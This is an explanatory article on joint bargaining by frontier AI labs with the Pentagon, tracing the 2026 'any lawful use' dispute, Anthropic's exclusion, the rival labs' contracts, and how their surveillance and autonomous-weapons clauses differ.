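# Joint bargaining by AI developers with a government buyer

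## The buyer, the sellers and the contracts

Joint bargaining by AI developers with a government buyer means that competing AI companies agree among themselves on the minimum terms each will accept for selling to a particular government. The sellers are the frontier labs, the few firms that develop the most capable AI models. In the United States, the main ones are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The buyer is the Pentagon, or US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

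Joint bargaining became a practical question in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted contracts that would let it use the labs' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight, and the Pentagon moved to cut it off. Anthropic's competitors signed. Each lab had negotiated alone, and whether they would have done better together depends first on what kind of buyer the Pentagon is and what the labs sell to it.

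### An unusual customer

Unlike most companies, a missile maker that dislikes a customer's terms mostly cannot look for another customer, because its own government is the main buyer and also decides which foreign governments may buy. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. Each seller in such a market has reason to accept poor terms, because if it refuses, a rival that accepts them will get the order.

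The term "monopsonist" only partly fits the Pentagon as a buyer of AI. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies, lists customers ranging from Fortune 500 firms to individual consumers. A lab that loses the Pentagon as a customer keeps a large commercial business. The Pentagon comes close to being a monopsonist in the narrower market for frontier models on classified American military networks, where the only possible customers are the Pentagon and other parts of the U.S. government.

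A side's outside option is what it can get elsewhere if the talks fail, and the side with the better one has less need to give way. A lab can fall back on its commercial sales and whatever other agencies still buy, while the Pentagon can fall back mainly on the other labs. The Pentagon's option was weak in February 2026. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, Anthropic's Claude was then the only model available on the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies for those networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Joint bargaining would weaken the buyer's outside option, because a buyer that turns one lab away gains nothing by going to the next if they all hold to the same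 terms.

A defence ministry's government can also change the rules the ministry must follow. The Pentagon itself issues its primary directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09. A presidential memorandum orders the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A contract that permits whatever the rules allow may therefore permit more next year than it does today, unless it refers to the rules as they stood on a particular date.

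An ordinary customer can only decline to buy, but the government can also compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which gives it power over private production for national defence. It can also shut a supplier out of its systems with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that the supplier's product endangers those systems. Officials threatened Anthropic with both in February 2026.

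### What the labs sell

A customer of a frontier lab pays for access to a model running on servers but does not own it. People or programs send requests to the model, which returns text, analysis or computer code, or carries out tasks with software tools the customer has connected to it. For secret work, the servers are on networks not connected to the internet. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, which runs on Amazon Web Services, as Anthropic announced that summer.

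The court described three layers of protection around the public version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and holds users to a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. Anthropic told the court that Claude Gov, the government version, refuses fewer requests. An addendum to the usage policy also lets agencies analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which civilian customers may not do.

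Labs attach such policies because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. A radar maker knows what its radar is for and tests it for that, but a lab sells the same model to people who write software, sort documents or plan operations, and any of them may use it for something nobody has tested it for. Anthropic gave this reason for the weapons exception, saying it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and did not trust it for that use. Its argument about surveillance was also partly about error, but it added a legal concern that Congress wrote the existing surveillance statutes before anyone could analyse data about Americans at the speed and scale that AI allows.

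Contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, as Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government contracts law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys software as an ordinary commercial product, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. The agency can ask for wider rights, but it needs the vendor's agreement, and the vendor often wants something in return.

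How well a developer can check and enforce its usage policy depends partly on where the model runs and who runs it. Once Claude runs in a classified cloud operated by a defence contractor, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model. Its head of public sector attested to this, and the Pentagon did not dispute it. Axios's sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough of the military's work to know if the military was following the policy. OpenAI describes a different set-up for its classified contract, in which the model stays in the cloud and OpenAI controls the software that monitors it.

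### The agreements of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made its first direct agreements with the four labs in the summer of 2025. OpenAI received its award in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs a month later (Breaking Defense, 2025). The office presented all four awards together on 14 July, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Soldier Systems, 2026).

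The ceiling is a limit on spending, and the government committed far less at signing. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement database's record of the OpenAI award, shows an initial commitment of $1,999,998, one percent of the headline figure. The entry, last updated on 31 March 2026, still put the total at about $2 million. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives the same opening sum for Anthropic, and the notice of Google's award in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same sum for Google. Most of the money at stake was in business that might follow. The district court recorded that, before the dispute, Anthropic expected several hundred million dollars of yearly revenue from the public sector in 2026, and billions over five years. The Pentagon's whole budget is close to a trillion dollars.

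Each award is legally an "other transaction", a kind of agreement for research and prototypes that lies outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the commercial default does not apply. Tillipman notes that an agency can use the flexibility of this form to secure broad rights, and a contractor can use it to write in restrictions. According to an analysis in Lawfare, disputes also follow whatever procedure the parties write into the agreement, within federal law. Bargaining strength matters so much here because no regulation supplies a fallback term if the weaker side fails to get the one it wants.

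Most of what outsiders know about the contents of the contracts comes from more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained through a records lawsuit and described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to exchange knowledge with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give the labs test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would report on how their models performed, advise on strategy, forecast the risks of future models, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises.

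Such terms describe a working partnership more than a sale of software, and they give each side some leverage in a negotiation. A lab whose engineers help shape the buyer's plans is harder to replace, but it also has more to lose, and the buyer has had a long time to assess the lab's rivals.

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. The labs and the Pentagon either fell out or reached agreement over these amendments, not the original texts. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, and has a section on "System Oversight" that the government redacted in full. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks, which may include one. One OpenAI document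 calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the document was a draft and the final contract lacks the phrase.

### The directive of January 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon at first seemed content with the labs' policies. Claude Gov came with restrictions that would have ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the district court found no sign that the Pentagon had objected. But in the autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff AI tools, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses".

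On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to all the department's contracts for AI services. In the AI strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026) he wrote that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to the contracts. Under such a clause, a military use must still be legal but no longer has to comply with the supplier's usage policy.

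In the memorandum, Hegseth also told the department to make the newest models available to its users within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. This makes the Pentagon more dependent on the companies at the frontier. He also ordered program managers to build systems from modules, so that they can quickly replace one component with another. Because this reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any single company, it improves its outside option against a lab that holds out alone, but it helps little if all the labs hold out together.

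The government has a serious case for the clause. Officials told Axios that the military cannot argue individual uses with a company before or after an operation, and that such decisions belong to the military, not to executives in Silicon Valley. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, raised a similar concern, telling The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the obligations of states. The district court also noted that Anthropic itself accepted the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude and find a vendor with fewer conditions.

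The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the clause removes the supplier's limits and so makes the government responsible for the risks, while the same memorandum loosens the government's means of managing them. The commentary criticises Hegseth for treating testing, security authorisation and contracting procedure as obstacles that a new board may waive.

Civilian agencies have moved in the same direction. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause giving agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" regardless of the vendor's commercial terms, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). If this first draft had been adopted unchanged, a lab that refused the Pentagon's clause would have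 faced nearly the same one at civilian agencies.

### Joint bargaining and its neighbours

Joint bargaining requires an agreement among sellers about the terms on which they will deal with a buyer. It would have occurred, for example, if Google, OpenAI and xAI had promised one another and Anthropic in February 2026 that none of them would sign a contract for classified networks without the two exceptions Anthropic wanted.

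In parallel conduct, labs take similar positions without agreeing to do so. In June 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that every use under its Pentagon contract had to fit its usage policies, and Anthropic meanwhile held the Pentagon to its own policy. So far as anyone has shown, each lab decided independently. A lab that decides independently can drop its policy at any time without breaking a promise to a competitor, so parallel conduct is easier to start and to abandon than joint bargaining.

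Companies that lobby jointly agree on what to ask of the state. In Anthropic's lawsuit, for example, a group of industrial trade associations filed a joint brief telling the court that their members did not know whether they could keep hosting Claude for purely commercial customers. The associations wanted a ruling and were not offering to sell on one set of terms while refusing another.

Price fixing is an agreement among sellers about what to charge, and price has hardly been an issue in the dispute with the Pentagon. In August 2025 the GSA announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025), and by September 2026 it was offering agencies discounts on ChatGPT, with charges based on use. If the labs agreed to end such discounts together, they would be fixing prices. An agreement to insist on a ban on autonomous weapons would leave each lab free to set its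 own prices, but it would still be an agreement among competitors to limit the terms on which they sell. Most of the legal danger comes from that similarity to price fixing.

It remains unclear whether the labs can lawfully bargain jointly without one of them making a separate deal, and whether the Pentagon would accept different terms if they did.

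## How the Pentagon negotiated with the labs one at a time in 2026

### Separate talks about the same demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to let the military use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had existing business to protect because Claude already ran on classified networks, while the other three could win new business there. OpenAI had until then chosen to stay out of classified work, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

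The talks with Anthropic are the best documented because its lawsuit put the correspondence in the court record. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use and kept only its two exceptions. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

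Michael therefore knew well before February how far Anthropic would go. He also objected to how its limits would work in practice. He later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of them. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

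The Pentagon took part in all of these talks, but each lab took part only in its own and mostly had to rely on the press and on whatever officials chose to tell it for news of its competitors. The first threat also appeared in the press. On 16 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would require the Pentagon's many contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. An Anthropic spokesperson still called the conversations productive.

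xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the first to accept. It had "recently" done so by 26 February, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, which added that few saw its model, Grok, as a full replacement for Claude. xAI gained entry to the classified networks. The Pentagon gained a second supplier there on its own terms, and could now tell the other labs that a competitor had signed.

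### From the ultimatum to OpenAI's contract

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then said the department had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

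Hegseth's remark about other vendors probably overstated the facts. xAI had accepted or was about to, but Altman later said that OpenAI's talks about classified work only "shifted into high gear" that same week. Pentagon officials had been surprised that OpenAI would consider such work at all. Anthropic was not part of those talks and could not easily check what Hegseth told it.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He knew what both penalties were, but he could not know whether OpenAI and Google would also hold out. If they did not, the Pentagon would soon have a replacement. Michael replied on X that Amodei was lying and had a "God-complex", according to *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel 2026, NPR).

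That evening Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo, which reached the newspapers within hours. He wrote that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. He also said OpenAI would seek its own deal to put its models on classified networks. He wanted a contract that covered every use except those that were unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployment, among which he included domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

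The memo showed that OpenAI, the most likely supplier of a replacement for Claude, wanted the same two limits as Anthropic. Axios judged that replacing Claude could become far harder if Google wanted them too. But OpenAI also said in the memo, the day before Anthropic's deadline, that it wanted to sell to the Pentagon.

On the morning of 27 February, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI shared "the few red lines" with Anthropic, and that other companies "independently agree with" them. At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation a little over an hour later.

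Altman met his staff that afternoon, just after Trump's order, and told them that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. According to a summary of the meeting reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), he said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack" (the layers of technical and human controls around a model), would not force OpenAI to override a refusal by the model, and was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. He announced an agreement a few hours later. OpenAI got its classified contract, and the Pentagon had a more plausible substitute for Claude on the day it began to remove Claude.

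### OpenAI asks for the same terms for everyone

In the post announcing the contract, Altman said OpenAI was asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, repeated the request and asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI also said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

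Altman described the request more strongly in his question-and-answer session on 28 February, saying that OpenAI had "negotiated to make sure similar terms would be offered to all other AI labs". The difference matters to the other labs because only a commitment would oblige the Pentagon to offer them similar terms. The contract passages that OpenAI published contain no such commitment.

Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, wrote that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Altman said that Anthropic had wanted specific prohibitions, while OpenAI was comfortable citing existing law, and that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control". But OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and it compared the two contracts only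 "based on what we know". If that is accurate, OpenAI did not know exactly what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic.

OpenAI improved its terms within days of signing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had conceded over the weekend that the company could not protect against an agency buying commercially available data. Analysis of such data, which can include the locations of people's phones, was one of the main sticking points in the talks that ended with Anthropic losing its Pentagon business. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans with its tools, including surveillance using bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's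 services.

The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation. That morning, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". The same day, the news site The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "straight up lies". Amodei had said that discussions continued, but by 7 March Michael had replied that there were "no active" negotiations, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether the leak ended the talks.

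### What employees did together

While the labs negotiated separately, employees of Google and OpenAI jointly published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" on or shortly before 26 February. They called on the leaders of both companies to put their differences aside and "continue to refuse" permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The word "continue" suggests that the signers believed neither company had yet agreed.

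They also wrote, in the passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted, that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they added, and they meant the letter to provide that knowledge.

The number of signatures grew quickly:

| Reported by | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
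| The Decoder, earliest count | 175 | nearly 50 | about 225 |
| Engadget, later count | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 |
| mr-branding, 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| Nolan, 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 |

The first two counts come from The Decoder and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The figures for 28 February come from a small blog, mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), but they fit the trend in the other counts. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand. In the counts that separate the two companies, most signatories were Google employees.

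OpenAI's case did not fit the letter's theory well. By the night of 26 February, the Pentagon, the press and OpenAI's competitors all knew that Altman shared Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI signed the next day. Knowing a rival's opinion helps a lab somewhat in deciding whether to hold out, but the lab still doesn't know what the rival will sign.

More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, and asked that Google adopt the same red lines for its Gemini model. On 27 February a coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and No Azure for Apartheid asked Amazon, Google and Microsoft to refuse the Pentagon too. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), the coalition asked for more than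 the open letter did. It wanted the companies to disclose their contracts with immigration and border agencies, and it extended its appeal to the frontier labs they invest in.

In April, as Google neared a classified contract, more than 560 of its employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur without their knowledge, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers at Google DeepMind. Google signed the contract within days or weeks.

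Hours after Anthropic sued on 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, also filed a brief supporting it, signing in a personal capacity. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Employees of the two companies filed another brief in a personal capacity in the federal appeals court in Washington on 13 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

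None of these acts committed an employer to anything. At least one employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the contract.

### The agreements of May and the months after

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI, a lesser-known AI developer. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, brought the total to seven, according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists the same seven and adds Oracle. Most of the eight are not frontier labs. Of the four labs that held agreements in 2025, only Anthropic was not on the list.

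All of the agreements reported on 1 May permit "lawful operational use". Google had signed that week, two months after OpenAI, and the Pentagon was still negotiating with Amazon late the evening before the announcement. Officials said they wanted to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations". They had depended on one company in February, and with several under contract, another refusal would do them less harm.

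Michael made the same point in September, telling reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with its maker, because the industry lead changes every month. He said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Work done through Palantir, including its Maven system, had moved months earlier. Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had an interest in describing the change as a success.

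The migration took longer than the February threats had implied. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the war with Iran in early March, a week after Hegseth had announced the designation. Moving most of the work took about six months, and the Pentagon needed the supplier it was expelling during that time.

Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and offered it for defensive work. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and Anthropic called the discussions productive. News reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model. MeriTalk reported that Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" but said the Pentagon would still not take Anthropic back as a vendor.

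A district judge in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company by two votes to one, in a case under a different statute. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It named its clashes with the government as a business risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026) noted in October. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported. The case was still open in mid-November. By then, OpenAI's and xAI's models were doing much of the classified work that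 Claude had done at the start of the year.

### Whether OpenAI undercut Anthropic

Critics of OpenAI point out that Altman expressed support for Anthropic's limits on Thursday, then accepted a contract permitting all lawful purposes on Friday, hours after the government had cut Anthropic off. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao called the additional safeguards "window dressing". Some users began a campaign to leave ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Altman conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good".

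He argued that moving quickly served the whole industry. He feared the dispute would end with the government seizing a lab or forcing one to supply it on the government's terms, and he thought a quick agreement on acceptable terms could calm the dispute. He asked for those terms to be open to everyone, and he publicly criticised the designation while admitting that OpenAI might one day face the same penalty. The timing on 27 February supports his defence a little, since Trump issued his order before OpenAI announced a deal.

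OpenAI also argued that its contract protected the red lines better than Anthropic's had, because OpenAI's own controls and cleared staff would back it up, while Anthropic had relied mainly on a usage policy. This is a reasonable argument about enforcement, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on military systems.

The deal failed to calm the dispute. Hegseth signed the designation four days later, and the Pentagon never restored Anthropic's business. The claim that OpenAI won terms for everyone is harder to judge. The other companies signed for "lawful operational use", but nobody outside the talks knows whether they also received OpenAI's right to run its own safeguards, or the surveillance language of 2 March. The Decoder only presumes that they accepted the same usage terms.

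Even if Altman was sincere, the deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. The Pentagon had previously had only one alternative to Anthropic, which few thought adequate. The deal gave it a second, much stronger one, so Anthropic's refusal hurt the Pentagon less.

No published account shows that the labs had an agreement for the deal to break. Altman used the word "independently" to describe the overlap between their red lines. OpenAI asked the Pentagon for equal terms but did not make its signature depend on what any other lab received. The closest companies came to collective action was a joint court brief from four trade bodies, including TechNet (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), and it sought only a ruling. OpenAI also announced in March that the Pentagon would convene a working group of frontier lab leaders on AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

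## Choosing which terms to bargain over

Labs that want to hold out together must first agree on which terms to insist on. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said they opposed the use of their models for mass domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons without human control. But their contract language differed so much that a joint promise to defend these red lines would have committed them to very little.

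### Three versions of two red lines

Anthropic's two exceptions to the any-lawful-use clause would have applied even to uses the government considered lawful. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. On surveillance, Anthropic also asked the Pentagon to promise not to collect Americans' public information in bulk, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*.

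OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard and set out its limits mainly by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies. Google accepted a similar standard with softer limits, quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

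| Subject | Anthropic sought | OpenAI signed | Google signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance and no bulk collection of Americans' public information | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, no intentional "domestic surveillance" | Model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | Model "should not be used for" such weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
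| Other uses the government considers lawful | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, and Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful decisions |
| Technical safeguards | Anthropic has no control once the model is on a classified network | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them on request |

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines OpenAI's weapons clause phrase by phrase. The clause bars the Pentagon from letting the model direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where a law or policy already requires human control.

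The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the government has called it a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the type of warfare. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog who consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the institution judging what is appropriate also wants to use the weapon.

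Google's clause is weaker still. In April the two sides were discussing language that would have barred the use of its Gemini model in autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026). In the signed version, the standard is only "appropriate" oversight. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, noted that the clause's "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, while "shall not" would. The clause is also ambiguous, because the oversight wording may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance with appropriate oversight.

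The Pentagon had proposed similar wording to Anthropic. According to The Decoder, citing an account in The Atlantic, the Pentagon's earlier drafts repeatedly softened its commitments with "as appropriate", and it offered to remove those words only on the last day of the talks. A joint text with one such qualifier would let every lab claim a common position while giving the buyer what it wanted.

### The example of bought data

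American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that current law does not stop the government from using AI to analyse massive amounts of this data, even if the result is in effect mass surveillance. Analysing everyone's records used to be too slow and expensive, but a model can read the whole database.

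Suppose a Pentagon analyst buys a month of phone locations for an American city and asks a model to work out where each phone's owner lives and which political meetings they attend. Anthropic's wording would rule this out because the analyst acquired data about Americans in bulk.

OpenAI's original wording probably would not stop the Pentagon from monitoring people with data it can buy on the open market. The Pentagon could argue that such data are not "private information", or that its internal rules on handling them keep the monitoring from being "unconstrained". An OpenAI spokesperson replied to such criticism that the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions. But the spokesperson was describing existing rules, which the Pentagon itself interprets.

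The language OpenAI added on 2 March closes the first gap by expressly covering "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", but it still bars only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) explains that unless the contract defines domestic surveillance, the parties may disagree about whether the ban covers information on individuals found during a broader task. If the analyst says the purpose is to find one foreign agent among the phones, the model could produce the same profiles of the same Americans, and the Pentagon could call them incidental.

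Although the two clauses look alike, Anthropic's depends on what data the model processes, which an inspector could establish from purchase records and logs, while OpenAI's depends on what the user meant to do. The Pentagon seems to have cared about the difference. In a leaked memo that The Decoder described, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused, and within days the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's version.

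### Who interprets the law, and as of what date

The strictness of a clause that refers to the law depends on how the party applying it interprets the law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant before obtaining a person's location records from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in an internal memo that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it buys, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. An AI supplier that had promised to permit "lawful" uses would have had to accept that interpretation or start a legal dispute.

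Tillipman writes that the government is the first and often the only party to interpret the terms when the technology is used, while a contractor's objection goes through a disputes process that may take months or years. Asked on X whether he worried about a later disagreement over what was legal, Altman answered, "Yes, I am." But letting a supplier settle such questions would be a serious problem for the Pentagon, because any disagreement might hold up an operation. Naming the forbidden conduct in the contract is less of a problem, since it leaves fewer questions for either side to settle.

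The law may also change after signing. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon must keep to them even if they later become looser. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published text does not achieve this. Courts normally read "lawful" to mean lawful at the time the contract is performed. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), federal regulators had signed contracts promising savings banks favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. The Supreme Court held that the new law applied to the banks anyway, leaving the question of whether the government owed them damages.

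Parties can write a "freezing clause", which ties a contract to the law as it stood at signing, but Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the federal government. Their precedents, however, mostly concern new laws that took away something a contract had promised. If Congress or the Pentagon only permitted a new use, a supplier's narrower limit would still be legal, Congress would keep all its powers, and the Pentagon would have bought less than the law allows. Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, also thinks that a clause tied to the rules of a particular date could be a real restriction. OpenAI's text gives the date of the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but she considers the date limited evidence without the rest of the contract.

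Developers who bargain jointly are safer writing out the limit itself, because a term such as "no bulk analysis of bought data on Americans" keeps the same meaning if the law changes.

### Safeguards, engineers and audits

Technical safeguards can stop a forbidden use before it happens. OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests, and can update them as it sees fit. But the contract also permits all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request, and nobody outside the talks knows. Altman told his staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests the arrangement depends on the Pentagon's goodwill.

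The Pentagon has good reason to be annoyed if a supplier can change a safeguard at any time, because a tool that worked in planning may then refuse a request during the operation. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this version drift and recommend that the military control when it upgrades and be able to return to an earlier version. A lab could address much of this concern by announcing changes in advance and letting the military test them. Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon can already test its models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

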